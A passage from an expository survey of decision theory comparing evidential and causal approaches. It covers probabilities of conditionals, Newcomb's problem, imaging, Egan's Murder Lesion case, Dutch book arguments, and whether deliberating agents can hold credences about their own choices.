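The drawback is that the agent must believe that its policy can never affect what it observes. That belief is false in the transparent Newcomb problem. A predictor fills a clear box with a fortune only if it expects the agent, on seeing the box full, to take that box alone and leave behind the smaller prize next to it. The agent's policy therefore affects whether it sees a full box. Garrabrant suggests treating the agent and the predictor's model of it as two instances of the agent and conditioning on both following the policy,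 so that the modelled agent's choice can affect what the real one sees. He finds this unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are.

A simpler remedy is for the agent to have credences about which policy it follows, as a fact about itself. It can then condition on that fact in the ordinary way, and the fact can be correlated with the predictor's behaviour. But credences about observations, acts and payoffs alone don't determine credences about policies, so the agent has to start with possibilities that also specify its policy.

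### Bradley's decision theory with conditionals

Conditioning on a conditional is not the only way to evaluate one. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, extends Jeffrey's theory so that conditionals have probabilities and values of their own. For simple conditionals, he adopts Stalnaker's thesis as an axiom and adds a companion for value:

P(A → C) = P(C|A)

V(A → C) = [V(A and C) − V(A)] × P(A)

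These formulas set the value of a truth that is certain, such as "2 + 2 = 4", at zero. The difference in square brackets is how much better things would be with C than one would expect from A alone. For the student, "if I study, I pass" is worth (10 − 9) × 0.5, or 0.5, and "if I party, I pass" is worth (12 − 5) × 0.5, or 3.5. Moving the zero doesn't change these differences. The result seems right, because she already expects to pass if she studies, so learning that she would pass even if she went to the party would be much better news.

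A further axiom covers sets of conditionals whose antecedents divide up all the possibilities, such as "if there is no train, I walk, and if there is a train, I take it". Under this axiom, the value of the set is the sum of the values of its conditionals. A plan's value is therefore the sum of the values of its outcomes in each state, weighted by the probability of the state. For the traveller this gives 7 for walking and 8 for a taxi, the same as Garrabrant's method apart from the choice of zero.

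This formula is close to the one in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic rival to Jeffrey's theory. Savage treated an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Bradley represents such an act as a conjunction of conditionals and concludes that Savage and Jeffrey were describing different parts of one theory. He also proves that credences and values of this kind represent an agent's preferences among conditional prospects if those preferences satisfy certain conditions.

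Bradley avoids triviality by giving up the assumption that conditionals obey Boolean logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The first line of Lewis's proof depends on that assumption. In Bradley's model, only ordinary propositions and simple conditionals have probabilities. The conjunction "C, and if A, then C" has none, so that line can't be stated in the model. Conditionals that share an antecedent still obey Boolean logic among themselves, which is enough for comparing what might happen given one act. But the agent has no general way to combine its credences in conditionals with its credences in facts.

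Bradley's treatment also helps with choices that unfold over time. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, study agents that always choose the plan with the highest value in Jeffrey's sense. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it ranks highest at the start still ranks highest at every later point the plan allows it to reach. The traveller who used the material conditional is not dynamically consistent, because she sets out planning to walk and then prefers a taxi when no train comes. Rothfus had already proved that agents who read plans as material conditionals can reverse their preferences in this way.

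Huttegger and Rothfus prove that the reversals cannot happen if conditionals have two of Bradley's properties. The first is that a plan's value is the sum of its parts' values, and the second is that the agent prefers "if A, B" to "if A, C" exactly when it prefers "A and B" to "A and C". By the first property, the best plan must contain the best conditional for each thing the agent might learn. By the second, if the agent might learn O, the best conditional is the one whose act makes "O and the act" most valuable. The agent will also rank that act highest after it learns O and conditions on it, so the agent has no reason to abandon the plan. The proof uses only how the agent values conditionals, and doesn't need an account of when they are true.

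Huttegger and Rothfus think that the "if" in a plan has to be indicative. They describe a job applicant with very low self-esteem who is nearly certain that a prestigious law firm will reject him. If he learned that the firm had made him an offer, he would conclude that the job was worse than he had thought and want to decline. If he instead supposes counterfactually that the firm had made the offer, his opinion of the job doesn't change, and he wants to accept. A plan for what to do when an offer arrives should fit what he would believe then, so he should plan to decline. This is a good reason for an evidential agent to build its plans from indicatives.

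An agent can instead keep Boolean logic and give up the guarantee that Stalnaker's thesis holds. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, use possibilities that consist of several worlds. In the simplest case, each possibility is a pair of worlds, the actual world and the world that is or would be actual on the supposition that A. "If A, C" is true of a pair when C is true in its second world. Conditionals are then ordinary propositions, and Jeffrey's theory applies to them unchanged.

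Whether the thesis holds now depends on the agent's credences. Suppose that when A is true, the two worlds in a pair are the same. Then the probability of "if A, C" equals P(C|A) exactly when the conditional is independent of A. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this independence arguably characteristic of evidential supposition, but conditioning can destroy it, for instance when the agent learns "A or (if A, C)". So the agent can still embed and learn the conditional, but its probability may no longer equal the conditional probability the agent uses for evaluation.

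They want such propositions because people care about what could have happened. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney, and a hospital prefers tossing a coin to just giving it to either of them. If the value of the toss is the average of the values of "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", it can't be higher than both. But "Bob gets it, and Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" is a different prospect from "Bob gets it, and would have got it anyway", and the hospital can reasonably value it more. Conditional propositions are useful here even if their probabilities never equal conditional probabilities.

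### Desire as belief

A conditional would store only the probability of a state given an act. An agent might hope to store the whole evaluation in a single belief, the belief that the act is good. This is the desire-as-belief thesis, on which

V(A) = P(A is good)

with values on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis attributed it to opponents of David Hume's view that belief cannot motivate anyone without a separate desire, and he argued in 1988 that it conflicts with decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), by Bradley and Stefánsson, points out that followers of Hume might want to accept it too, since "good" can simply mean "satisfies my desires".

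The simplest of Lewis's arguments adds a premise called invariance, which says that learning A does not change the value of A. If the thesis holds both before and after the agent learns A, then learning A can't change its credence that A is good, so "A is good" must be independent of A. But conditioning can make them dependent. Suppose that A and "A is good" are independent and each have a probability of 1/2, and the agent learns that at least one of them is true. Its credence that A is good rises to 2/3, but its credence that A is good given A is still 1/2, so conditioning has led the agent to violate the thesis.

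Russell and Hawthorne draw a stranger conclusion from the thesis. An agent that learns "A, or A is good" and then learns A ends up in the same state as if it had learned A directly. They infer that learning "A, or A is good" leaves the value of A unchanged, so by the thesis it also leaves the agent's credence that A is good unchanged. But learning this would raise that credence unless the agent was already certain that A is either true or good. The agent must therefore be certain of this from the start, so if it discovered that a flood would not be good, it would have to conclude that a flood was coming.

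Bradley and Stefánsson object to invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a certain truth is the average of V(A) and V(not A), weighted by the probabilities of A and not-A. As A approaches certainty, the weight on V(not A) approaches zero, so V(A) approaches the value of a certain truth. If that value is fixed at zero, V(A) must approach zero as the agent becomes sure of A. This fits the idea of news value. People who are almost certain that they will survive the day would not be excited to hear that they will, though they would be devastated to hear that they won't.

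The strength of this objection depends on how one measures desire. If the student's values stay on their original scale, studying is worth 9 both before and after she decides. Russell and Hawthorne update values in this way, which makes invariance automatic. Bradley and Stefánsson reset the zero after each piece of news, so once she is certain that she will study, studying is worth 0. At any one time the two scales differ only by a constant and rank every act the same way, so the choice between them doesn't affect EDT. The choice does matter to desire-as-belief, because that thesis equates values with credences, and the zero point for credences is fixed.

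Lewis defended invariance by arguing that a fully specific possibility already includes the facts about what is good in it, so a change in the agent's beliefs can't alter the value the agent gives it. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument requires propositions that describe their own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that such propositions exist.

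They also give a case against the thesis that does not depend on invariance. Suppose Ann and Bob have fallen overboard, and you are 95% certain that it would be good to save Ann. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. By the thesis, your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be about 1.9, which is impossible. You can avoid this only by being less than 50% sure that saving Ann would be good, or by caring much less about a second friend once the first is safe. The example also works against versions of the thesis based on causal decision theory, and it seems decisive against any version on which goodness does not come in degrees.

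John Broome proposed a better formula in 1991, on which the value of A is the goodness one expects given A:

V(A) = sum over g of g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

This is Jeffrey's formula with the worlds sorted by how good they are. It avoids the problem with Ann and Bob, but it contains conditional probabilities again. To replace them with unconditional probabilities, the agent would need a proposition "A is good to degree g" whose probability always equals P(the world is good to degree g | A). Lewis's theorem about conditionals rules out any fixed proposition of this kind, so Broome refused to make the replacement.

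Bradley and Stefánsson allow the proposition that an act is "good to degree g" to change. When an agent learns A, the values of the worlds where A is true shift towards zero, so "good to degree g" picks out a different set of worlds. Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit had suggested in 2004 that "good" might depend on the agent's attitudes in this way. Such an agent can desire an act exactly as much as it expects the act to be good, but the proposition it believes when it calls the act good may change with each piece of news.

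## Expected utility from conditional probabilities and from probabilities of conditionals

An evidential agent can evaluate an act without having a credence in any conditional. Causal decision theorists think the agent should have such credences and decide by them, because P(S|A) is sometimes the wrong probability to use. The dispute has practical consequences only because P(S|A) can differ from the probability that S would be the case if the agent did A. When they differ, the expected utilities calculated from them sometimes favour different acts.

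### Stalnaker's letter and Newcomb's problem

Stalnaker had proposed that the probability of a conditional is a conditional probability, but he was also one of the first to suggest that choice needs something else. In a letter of 21 May 1972, which appeared in print as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1980), he defined the expected utility of an act A as

U(A) = sum over S of P(A > S) × V(S)

where the S are the possible outcomes and A > S is the conditional "if I did A, S would result". His reason was that an act can be evidence for a good outcome without helping to bring it about. In such a case P(S|A) is higher than P(S), but "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to do A. Someone who acted on it would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stayed the same.

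Stalnaker had just learned of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick had published in 1969. In this problem, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
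|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever she does, and that she is as likely to take one box as both. Her credence that the million is there is then 0.5. Jeffrey's formula gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

so by the evidential rule she should take one box. But her choice can't affect what is already in the box. The probability that she would find the million is therefore 0.5 for both acts, and Stalnaker's formula gives

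U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

U(both) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, and it would do so whatever her credence in the million.

Stalnaker still used conditioning as the rule for learning. After taking both boxes, the agent should condition on having done so and bet that the opaque box is empty. If she had taken one box, she should have bet that it was full. In his view, this gives her no reason to regret her choice, because choosing differently would have changed only the fair betting odds.

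He also pointed out that the formula can handle cases where an agent doesn't know why two things are correlated. Suppose a man deciding whether to smoke thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and a nervous disposition that leads people to smoke. To add some numbers, suppose that on either hypothesis 20% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers get cancer, and that half of people smoke. If smoking is the cause, it would raise his risk from 4% to 20%. If the gene is the cause, his risk is 12% whether or not he smokes. Averaging the two hypotheses, his probability of cancer is 16% if he were to smoke and 8% if he were not to. This 8-point gap is half the 16-point gap between the conditional probabilities, which seems right for someone who thinks there is an even chance that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

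### Gibbard and Harper's rule, and imaging

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave causal decision theory (CDT) its classic statement in 1978. Their rule is to choose the act that maximises

U(A) = sum over S of P(A > S) × V(A and S)

which differs from Jeffrey's formula only in the probability. They assumed conditional excluded middle, the principle that either A > S or A > not-S is true. Without it, the rule can go badly wrong. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose that neither "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" nor "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" is true, because nothing settles how the coin would land. Both then have probability 0, the bet gets an expected utility of 0, and the rule permits the agent to take it.

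Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle for this kind of case. His 1981 version therefore uses conditionals about chances, such as "if you took the bet, heads would have a chance of 1/2". An agent works out the value of an act under each hypothesis about how the chances depend on what it does, then averages these values using its present credences in the hypotheses. This still assumes that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. James Joyce, who favours a more general theory, doubts this. It is hard to believe, for example, that there is a fact about the chance that a child you never had would have become a dentist.

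Joyce's theory uses imaging, an operation that Lewis introduced in 1976. Instead of scaling up the worlds where A is true, as conditioning does, imaging on A moves the probability of each world to the nearest world where A is true. In Newcomb's problem, the nearest world to one where the agent takes both boxes is a world where she takes one box and the contents are the same:

| World | Original credence | Conditioned on taking one box | Imaged on taking one box |
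|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

On Stalnaker's account, A > C is true at a world exactly when C is true at the closest world where A is true. Imaging on A moves each world's probability to that closest A-world, so the probability of C after imaging on A is always P(A > C). The probability of a conditional can therefore match the probability of C on the supposition of A for every credence function when supposing A means imaging on it rather than conditioning on it.

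Fusco illustrates the difference with a watch in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Someone who doesn't know how wealthy she is learns that she owns a Rolex. This is good evidence that she is rich, so conditioning raises her probability that she is. Imaging lowers it, because getting a Rolex would cost her a lot of money.

Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel allow imaging to spread a world's probability over several A-worlds, so they don't need a single nearest one. Gallow proves that their theory agrees with Lewis's and with Gibbard and Harper's when it is settled what each act would lead to. Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities, and that these are in turn conditional probabilities. Causal decision theory and EDT therefore differ in the proposition on which the agent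 conditions, since EDT requires it to be the act itself.

### Which conditionals should guide a choice

Lewis thought that the two sides in Newcomb's problem were convinced by different conditionals. People who take one box are convinced by the indicative "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", while people who take both are convinced by the counterfactual that they would be $1,000 poorer if they took only one.

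Counterfactuals can be read in two ways, so a decision theory that uses them must also specify the reading. Suppose an agent took both boxes and got $1,000. "If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have got a million" can sound true, and so can "if you had taken one box, it would still have been empty". Causal decision theory needs the second reading rather than the first, which philosophers call backtracking because it involves reasoning from the act back to its causes.

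Keith DeRose argued in 2010 that the conditionals people use in deliberation are indicatives. He included sentences with "were", such as "if we were to leave the house unpainted, it would soon look shabby", which most philosophers had classed as counterfactuals. Replying to his critic David Barnett, DeRose (2012) explains that the "were" still affects the literal meaning of such a sentence, by excluding backtracking, and that this matters in deliberation. There is some support for this classification. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* observes that "if I leave at 4 pm" suggests that the decision is still open, whereas the subjunctive version suggests that the speaker has more or less ruled out leaving then.

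Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, shows that even if DeRose is right, it doesn't follow that the agent should use P(S|A), although people usually judge indicatives that way. He holds that an indicative about the future concerns only the ways the world can develop from now on, all of which share the same past. If the opaque box is empty, it is empty in every future in which the agent takes it, so "if I take one box, I will get a million" is already false. Its probability is therefore the probability that the million is there, which is 0.5 in the example above rather than 0.99. Cantwell thinks that causal decision theorists were unwise to choose counterfactuals, since indicatives about the future cannot backtrack. Zhao, in *Intervention and the Probabilities of Indicative Conditionals*, likewise holds that some indicatives have a second reading whose probability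 differs from the conditional probability. So grammatical mood doesn't determine which expected utility to use.

Brian Hedden raised a different question in 2023, when he argued that counterfactual decision theory is better than causal decision theory. He used three kinds of case:

- You want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock away and break the window instead. Your throw would cause a good result, but there is no point in throwing.
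- You like walks, and can go for one or stay at home. A walk doesn't cause you to get what you want, since it *is* what you want.
- You can bet on whether the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together guarantee that you take bet A. Bet A pays $1 if they do and loses $10 if they don't. Bet B pays $10 or loses $1. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

Gallow replies that causal decision theorists have always used counterfactuals, and that by "causal" they meant what an agent can influence. Whether you throw makes no difference to whether the window breaks, so under every existing version of the theory you should keep your rock. The formulas also include the value of the walk, because they use V(A and S), the value of the act together with the state.

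The bets are a harder case. B seems better whether or not the proposition is true. But if you take B, the laws and the initial state can't have guaranteed that you would take A, so you lose $1. If you take A, you almost certainly win $1. On one view of counterfactuals, the distant past would have been very slightly different if you had chosen differently. On that view, bet A would win if you took it, and every version of causal decision theory recommends it.

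On Lewis's view, a small miracle would instead have broken the actual laws. Gallow argues that bet A would then lose $10 if you are in fact going to take B. By Gibbard and Harper's rule, A is better only if your credence that you will take it is above 9/11. Gallow seems right about the history, but the third case shows that two causal agents can disagree because they understand counterfactuals differently. It also shows that an agent's credence about its own act can affect what CDT recommends.

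### Two coins

Fusco, in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, has an example that separates the two probabilities without a predictor. Two coins, A and B, come from the same factory. Either both have a 0.9 chance of landing heads or both have a 0.1 chance, and you consider these hypotheses equally likely. If someone flips both coins, the conditional probability that B lands heads given that A does is

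(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.82

because a head on A is evidence that the coins favour heads. Now take each hypothesis separately. Given either one, the flips are independent, so the chance of heads on B given heads on A is just 0.9 or 0.1. The average of these is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that the probability of a counterfactual is an average of this kind, the expected conditional chance. Under his proposal, the probability that B would land heads if A did is 0.5.

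The difference matters to a bettor. Suppose you pay $0.65 for a bet that pays $1 if both coins land heads, with a refund if A lands tails. You also sell a similar bet for $60 that pays $100. If both coins land heads, you lose $39.65. If A lands heads and B lands tails, you gain $59.35. If A lands tails, everyone gets their money back.

You are holding coin A, and nobody has flipped B yet. If you put A down with heads facing up, you learn nothing about the bias, so B is still as likely to land heads as tails, and you can expect to gain $9.85. If you flip A, the bets stand only when it lands heads, and B then has a 0.82 probability of landing heads too. Counting the refunds, you can expect to lose about $10.92.

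Fusco proves that a single formula covers both cases:

EU(M) = sum over chance hypotheses and outcomes of P(hypothesis) × chance of the outcome given M × V(outcome)

Here M is the agent's move. If M is the act A itself, as when you place the coin, the formula conditions the chances on A within each hypothesis, but the hypotheses keep their original weights. This gives the causal value. If M is to leave things alone, A happens more often on some hypotheses than on others. A called-off bet refunds its price, so only the cases where A happens affect what the bet is worth. Of the cases where coin A lands heads, 90% come from the hypothesis that favours heads, which makes the probability for B

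0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the result is the evidential value. Fusco also states the formula with conditionals, using van Fraassen's sequences of worlds.

An evidential agent who knows that she is placing the coin would condition on "I place A heads up", and given that proposition the probability of heads on B is 0.5, so the example doesn't show that EDT gives bad advice. The formula does explain how someone can use both probabilities sensibly. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist treats the choice like placing a coin, as something that comes from outside the process it might give evidence about, while the evidentialist treats it like a flip, because the predictor detected whatever made the agent choose as she did.

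### The collapse lemma and Murder Lesion

The difference between P(A > S) and P(S|A) disappears if the agent evaluates the counterfactual on the supposition that she does A. Gibbard and Harper proved this in their original paper, and the proof needs modus ponens and conditional excluded middle. Fusco explains its consequences for CDT in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*.

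1. Suppose that A is true. If A > S is true as well, S follows by modus ponens.
2. Suppose instead that A and S are both true but A > S is not. By conditional excluded middle, A > not-S is true, and by modus ponens S is false, which is a contradiction. So A > S is true.
3. Therefore "A and (A > S)" is true in exactly the same worlds as "A and S", and the two have the same probability.
4. Dividing both by P(A) gives P(A > S | A) = P(S|A).

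In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the agent would find the million if she took one box is 0.5. Given that she does take one box, this probability is 0.99, because her act is evidence about which counterfactuals are true, even though it doesn't affect them.

Lewis's use of chances doesn't avoid the result. When A is true, "if A, the chances would be such-and-such" is true just when the chances are such-and-such. Fusco shows that averaging these chances on the supposition that A again gives P(S|A). Causal modelling relies on a similar principle, which researchers call consistency: an intervention that sets something to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else (Sjölander 2026, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*). A few philosophers reject the principle for counterfactuals, but giving it up would be a major concession to make just to avoid the lemma.

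An example that Andy Egan published in 2007 makes the lemma a problem for CDT. Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred, a dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion makes people murderous and ruins their aim. Mary thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion and probably won't shoot.

To give the case some numbers, let a hit be worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. Mary would miss if she had the lesion and hit if she didn't. Her credence that she will shoot is 0.2. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.9 given that she shoots and 0.15 given that she doesn't, which makes 0.3 overall. So the probability that she would hit if she shot is 0.7, and

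U(shoot) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

V(shoot) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

By the causal rule, Mary should shoot. But most people agree with Egan that she shouldn't, because if she shoots, she almost certainly has the lesion and will miss.

Egan thinks CDT goes wrong by using Mary's initial views about what her acts would cause, when she can already foresee how those views will change. Once she shoots, she will learn that she has, and her credence that she would hit if she shot will drop from 0.7 to 0.1. People normally treat their future credences as better informed than their present ones, so Mary should use the 0.1 now. This means weighting outcomes by P(A > S | A), which equals P(S|A) by the lemma, so a causal agent who follows Egan's advice becomes an evidential agent.

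Egan agrees that the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, but his rule, combined with the lemma, implies that she should take only one. So the rule is not the intermediate between CDT and EDT that it seemed to be, at least on Gibbard and Harper's account of counterfactuals.

Causalists have several replies. The simplest is that the argument from future credences restates the evidential argument from Newcomb's problem, which they have already rejected. This reply is consistent, but on their view Mary should still shoot.

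Fusco prefers to question whether agents should always learn by conditioning. The triviality proof for "might" is already a problem for that rule, and she suggests that conditionals about chances may behave like "might", so that accepting such a conditional changes a person's credences directly. Conditioning would then be the wrong way to predict what Mary will believe about her aim. The idea is attractive because it uses the triviality results to defend CDT. But it needs a worked-out alternative rule for learning, and Mary's worry about her aim seems to remain under any sensible rule.

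Another reply is that Mary hasn't finished deliberating. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco uses Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which learning what is at stake changes an agent's credences about what it will do. When Mary sees that shooting looks good, she becomes more confident that she will shoot, and so more confident that she has the lesion. On the numbers above, shooting stops looking better than not shooting when her credence that she will shoot reaches about 0.47. She then has no reason to move that credence in either direction. This outcome is better than a firm decision to shoot, but the model still doesn't require her to put the gun down.

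Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, discusses unstable decisions that include a safe option. Mary's choice is one of these. In such cases, CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. Causalists can therefore adopt a version of CDT that allows caution, or argue that risk aversion is irrational and so the wish to play it safe is too.

### A sure loss for causal agents

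Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, gives a Dutch book argument that is meant to apply whenever an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. A Dutch book is a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

Mary can again serve as the example. Before she decides, a bookmaker offers her a ticket. If she shoots, it pays 4 minus the value of the outcome, so she gets 14 for a miss and pays 6 for a hit. If she doesn't shoot, it pays nothing. Her credence is 0.18 that she will shoot and miss, and 0.02 that she will shoot and hit, so the ticket is worth

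0.18 × 14 − 0.02 × 6 = 2.4

and she buys it for 2. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 1. By the causal rule, the ticket is now worth 0.3 × 14 − 0.7 × 6 = 0 if she shoots, and it is also worth 0 if she doesn't. She therefore sells it, whatever she decides about Alfred, and has lost 1 for nothing.

In general, the ticket's advance value is the gap between the two expectations multiplied by the probability of the act. If both the gap and the probability are above zero, the agent will buy the ticket at some price. Both trades are choices, so the problem remains even if CDT is a rule for choosing and not for believing. Buying the ticket has no effect on whether Mary shoots or has the lesion, so under CDT she values it using her ordinary credences. When she decides whether to shoot, CDT requires her to suppose the act counterfactually.

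A better objection is that Mary should foresee the second offer and refuse the first. But the bookmaker can make the second offer whether or not she has bought a ticket, and she will then take 1 in return for promising to pay whatever the ticket would have paid. Looking ahead, she expects to lose 1.4 if she doesn't buy a ticket and exactly 1 if she does, so she buys one.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* (Demski 2019) uses a similar arrangement in a story from Gibbard and Harper. A traveller must choose between two cities. Death will wait in one of them, and almost always picks the one the traveller will choose. A causal agent who is evenly undecided thinks he has a 50% chance of escaping, so as he sets out, he will pay 1 for a bet that pays 3 if he survives. A moment later he conditions on his choice and thinks he will almost certainly die. He then accepts 0.5 in return for promising to pay 3 if he survives,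 which leaves him 0.5 worse off whatever happens. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) develops a related argument, in which a causal agent loses money in expectation on a single choice and then loses for certain over a series of choices.

One reader of Demski's post objected that bets can change the decision. Suppose an agent will take the left path unless a cosmic ray disrupts its circuits. Going right is then evidence of a very harmful malfunction, although it wouldn't cause one. If a bet were large enough to make the right path attractive, going right would no longer be evidence of a malfunction, because the agent would have an ordinary reason to do so. Demski answers by making the bets tiny. In his example, the agent loses less than a millionth of a unit of utility. He concedes that the possible loss shrinks with the probability of the act,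 and that the argument doesn't apply to acts with probability zero.

The causalists' best defence is that a causal agent who thinks Newcomb's problem through becomes certain that she will take both boxes. Causal and evidential decision theory then agree about what she can expect from taking both. They still disagree about taking one box, but a ticket that pays only if she takes one box is worth almost nothing to her.

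In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz answers an argument by Arif Ahmed. An agent can press a button, which costs her $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw it and earns her $1 otherwise. She can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and bets, she loses $0.50 whatever the predictor foresaw. Ahmed argues that a causal agent will do both if she starts out thinking the predictor probably expected her to press. Schwarz replies that this credence should change as she deliberates. If she decides not to press, she becomes confident that the predictor foresaw that, and she can expect to win $0.50 from the bet. This is the best state in which her deliberation can settle, so she should end up there and avoid the loss.

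Mary has no such way out. If she were certain that she wouldn't shoot, shooting would look good, and if she were certain that she would, it would look terrible. Her deliberation is stable only when her probability of shooting is 0.47, where the counterfactual expectation of shooting is 0 and the conditional expectation is still −8. The bookmaker can therefore still sell her a ticket, unless something unrelated to the lesion, such as a coin toss, determines what she does. Shooting would then be no further evidence of the lesion, and the two expectations would agree. Demski's argument therefore seems to succeed against causal agents who remain undecided when their acts are evidence about the outcome, which is a narrower class than he intended.

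Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, holds that the two expectations should be equal in real situations. He doesn't think agents should simply follow EDT, though, or calculate one expectation from the other, because EDT fails in Troll Bridge, a puzzle about logical reasoning. He also points out that experience may not make the expectations equal. Imagine a repeated Newcomb problem with $1 in the small box, up to $10 in the large one and a perfect predictor. An agent who is unsure what she will do takes one box and finds $10. If she believes that the contents don't depend on her choice, she concludes that she would have got $11 by taking both. She never observes what would have happened, so nothing corrects her. A conditional bet on what she would get from both boxes would be called off in this round, and would be settled only in rounds where she takes both and finds $1.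 Demski suggests that rational counterfactual beliefs need an extra constraint to make them match the conditional ones, but he hasn't yet constructed one.

Sjölander compares the theories by how well people would do, on average, if a policymaker chose which one they follow. If people's beliefs are accurate and their decision theory affects them only through their acts, CDT does at least as well as EDT. An agent would do better still by following what Sjölander calls personal decision theory, which maximises the agent's own counterfactual utility instead of the population average.

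In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor might detect which theory someone follows, for example from her eye movements or brain activity. Switching people from EDT to CDT then benefits them only if it raises the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that ratio is one in a thousand, so EDT is the better theory to teach even if the predictor is only slightly perceptive. A causalist can accept this and still take both boxes, because the policymaker acts before the prediction and the agent acts after it.

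## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between

Several of the arguments about Mary relied on her credence that she would shoot. The bookmaker's ticket was worth buying only because that credence was above zero, and in Skyrms's model the credence rises and falls as she deliberates. An evidential agent seems to need such a credence for every act it considers, since Jeffrey's formula uses P(S|A), which is P(A and S) divided by P(A). But some philosophers deny that people can have credences about what they will do while they are still deciding. If they are right, the agent has no P(A) to use in the formula.

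### The weak and strong theses

The American philosopher Isaac Levi summed up this view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of it:

- Weak thesis: an agent does not give a credence of 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing between.
- Strong thesis: she does not give them any credences at all.

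Both theses are about the choice the student is making now. On Monday she can be 50% confident that she will study on Friday, and on Friday her friends can still bet on whether she will. But according to the strong thesis, she can't have a credence about whether she will study while she is deciding on Friday.

The strong thesis also affects credences about other things. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, points out that if an event E is more likely given an act A than given not-A, a credence in E determines a credence in A:

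P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not A)]

The student's credence in passing was 0.6 overall, 0.9 given that she studies and 0.3 given that she doesn't. Her credence that she will study must therefore be (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 0.5. If she has no such credence while she deliberates, she can't have an overall credence in passing either. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek finds this hard to accept. Someone choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq may know that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can't have any credence that she will worry.

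This is a bigger problem for causal decision theory than for EDT. Mary's causal calculation used her overall credence of 0.3 that she has the lesion, which is an average of 0.9 and 0.15 weighted by her credences that she will and won't shoot. She can't have that overall credence without credences about her acts. Her evidential calculation for shooting used only the 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent doesn't need an overall credence, because taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever her credence in the million. In Mary's case, neither option comes out ahead at every credence in the lesion.

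Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes that both theories are unacceptable in their usual forms and that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He describes the predictor as reliable in the sense that people nearly always choose what it predicted. To calculate the probability of a prediction given a choice from this, the agent needs credences in the predictions, and these imply credences in her own acts. But the problem can also be described so that the agent knows the predictor correctly foresees 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both. She then already has the conditional probabilities that EDT uses.

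### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn thinks that almost anyone would find it absurd to have credences about things one can make true at will. One of his arguments concerns betting. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, it goes roughly like this:

1. A credence shows itself in the odds at which a person will bet. Someone with a credence of 2/3 in A should pay up to 10 for a ticket that pays 15 if A is true, and up to 4 for a ticket that pays 6.
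2. If A is one of her own options, she will bet on A when the bet would make A her best option, and not otherwise.
3. Whether the bet does this depends on the net gain, which is the prize minus the price. Bets at the same odds can have different net gains.
4. So there are no particular odds at which she is willing to bet on A, and she has no credence in A.

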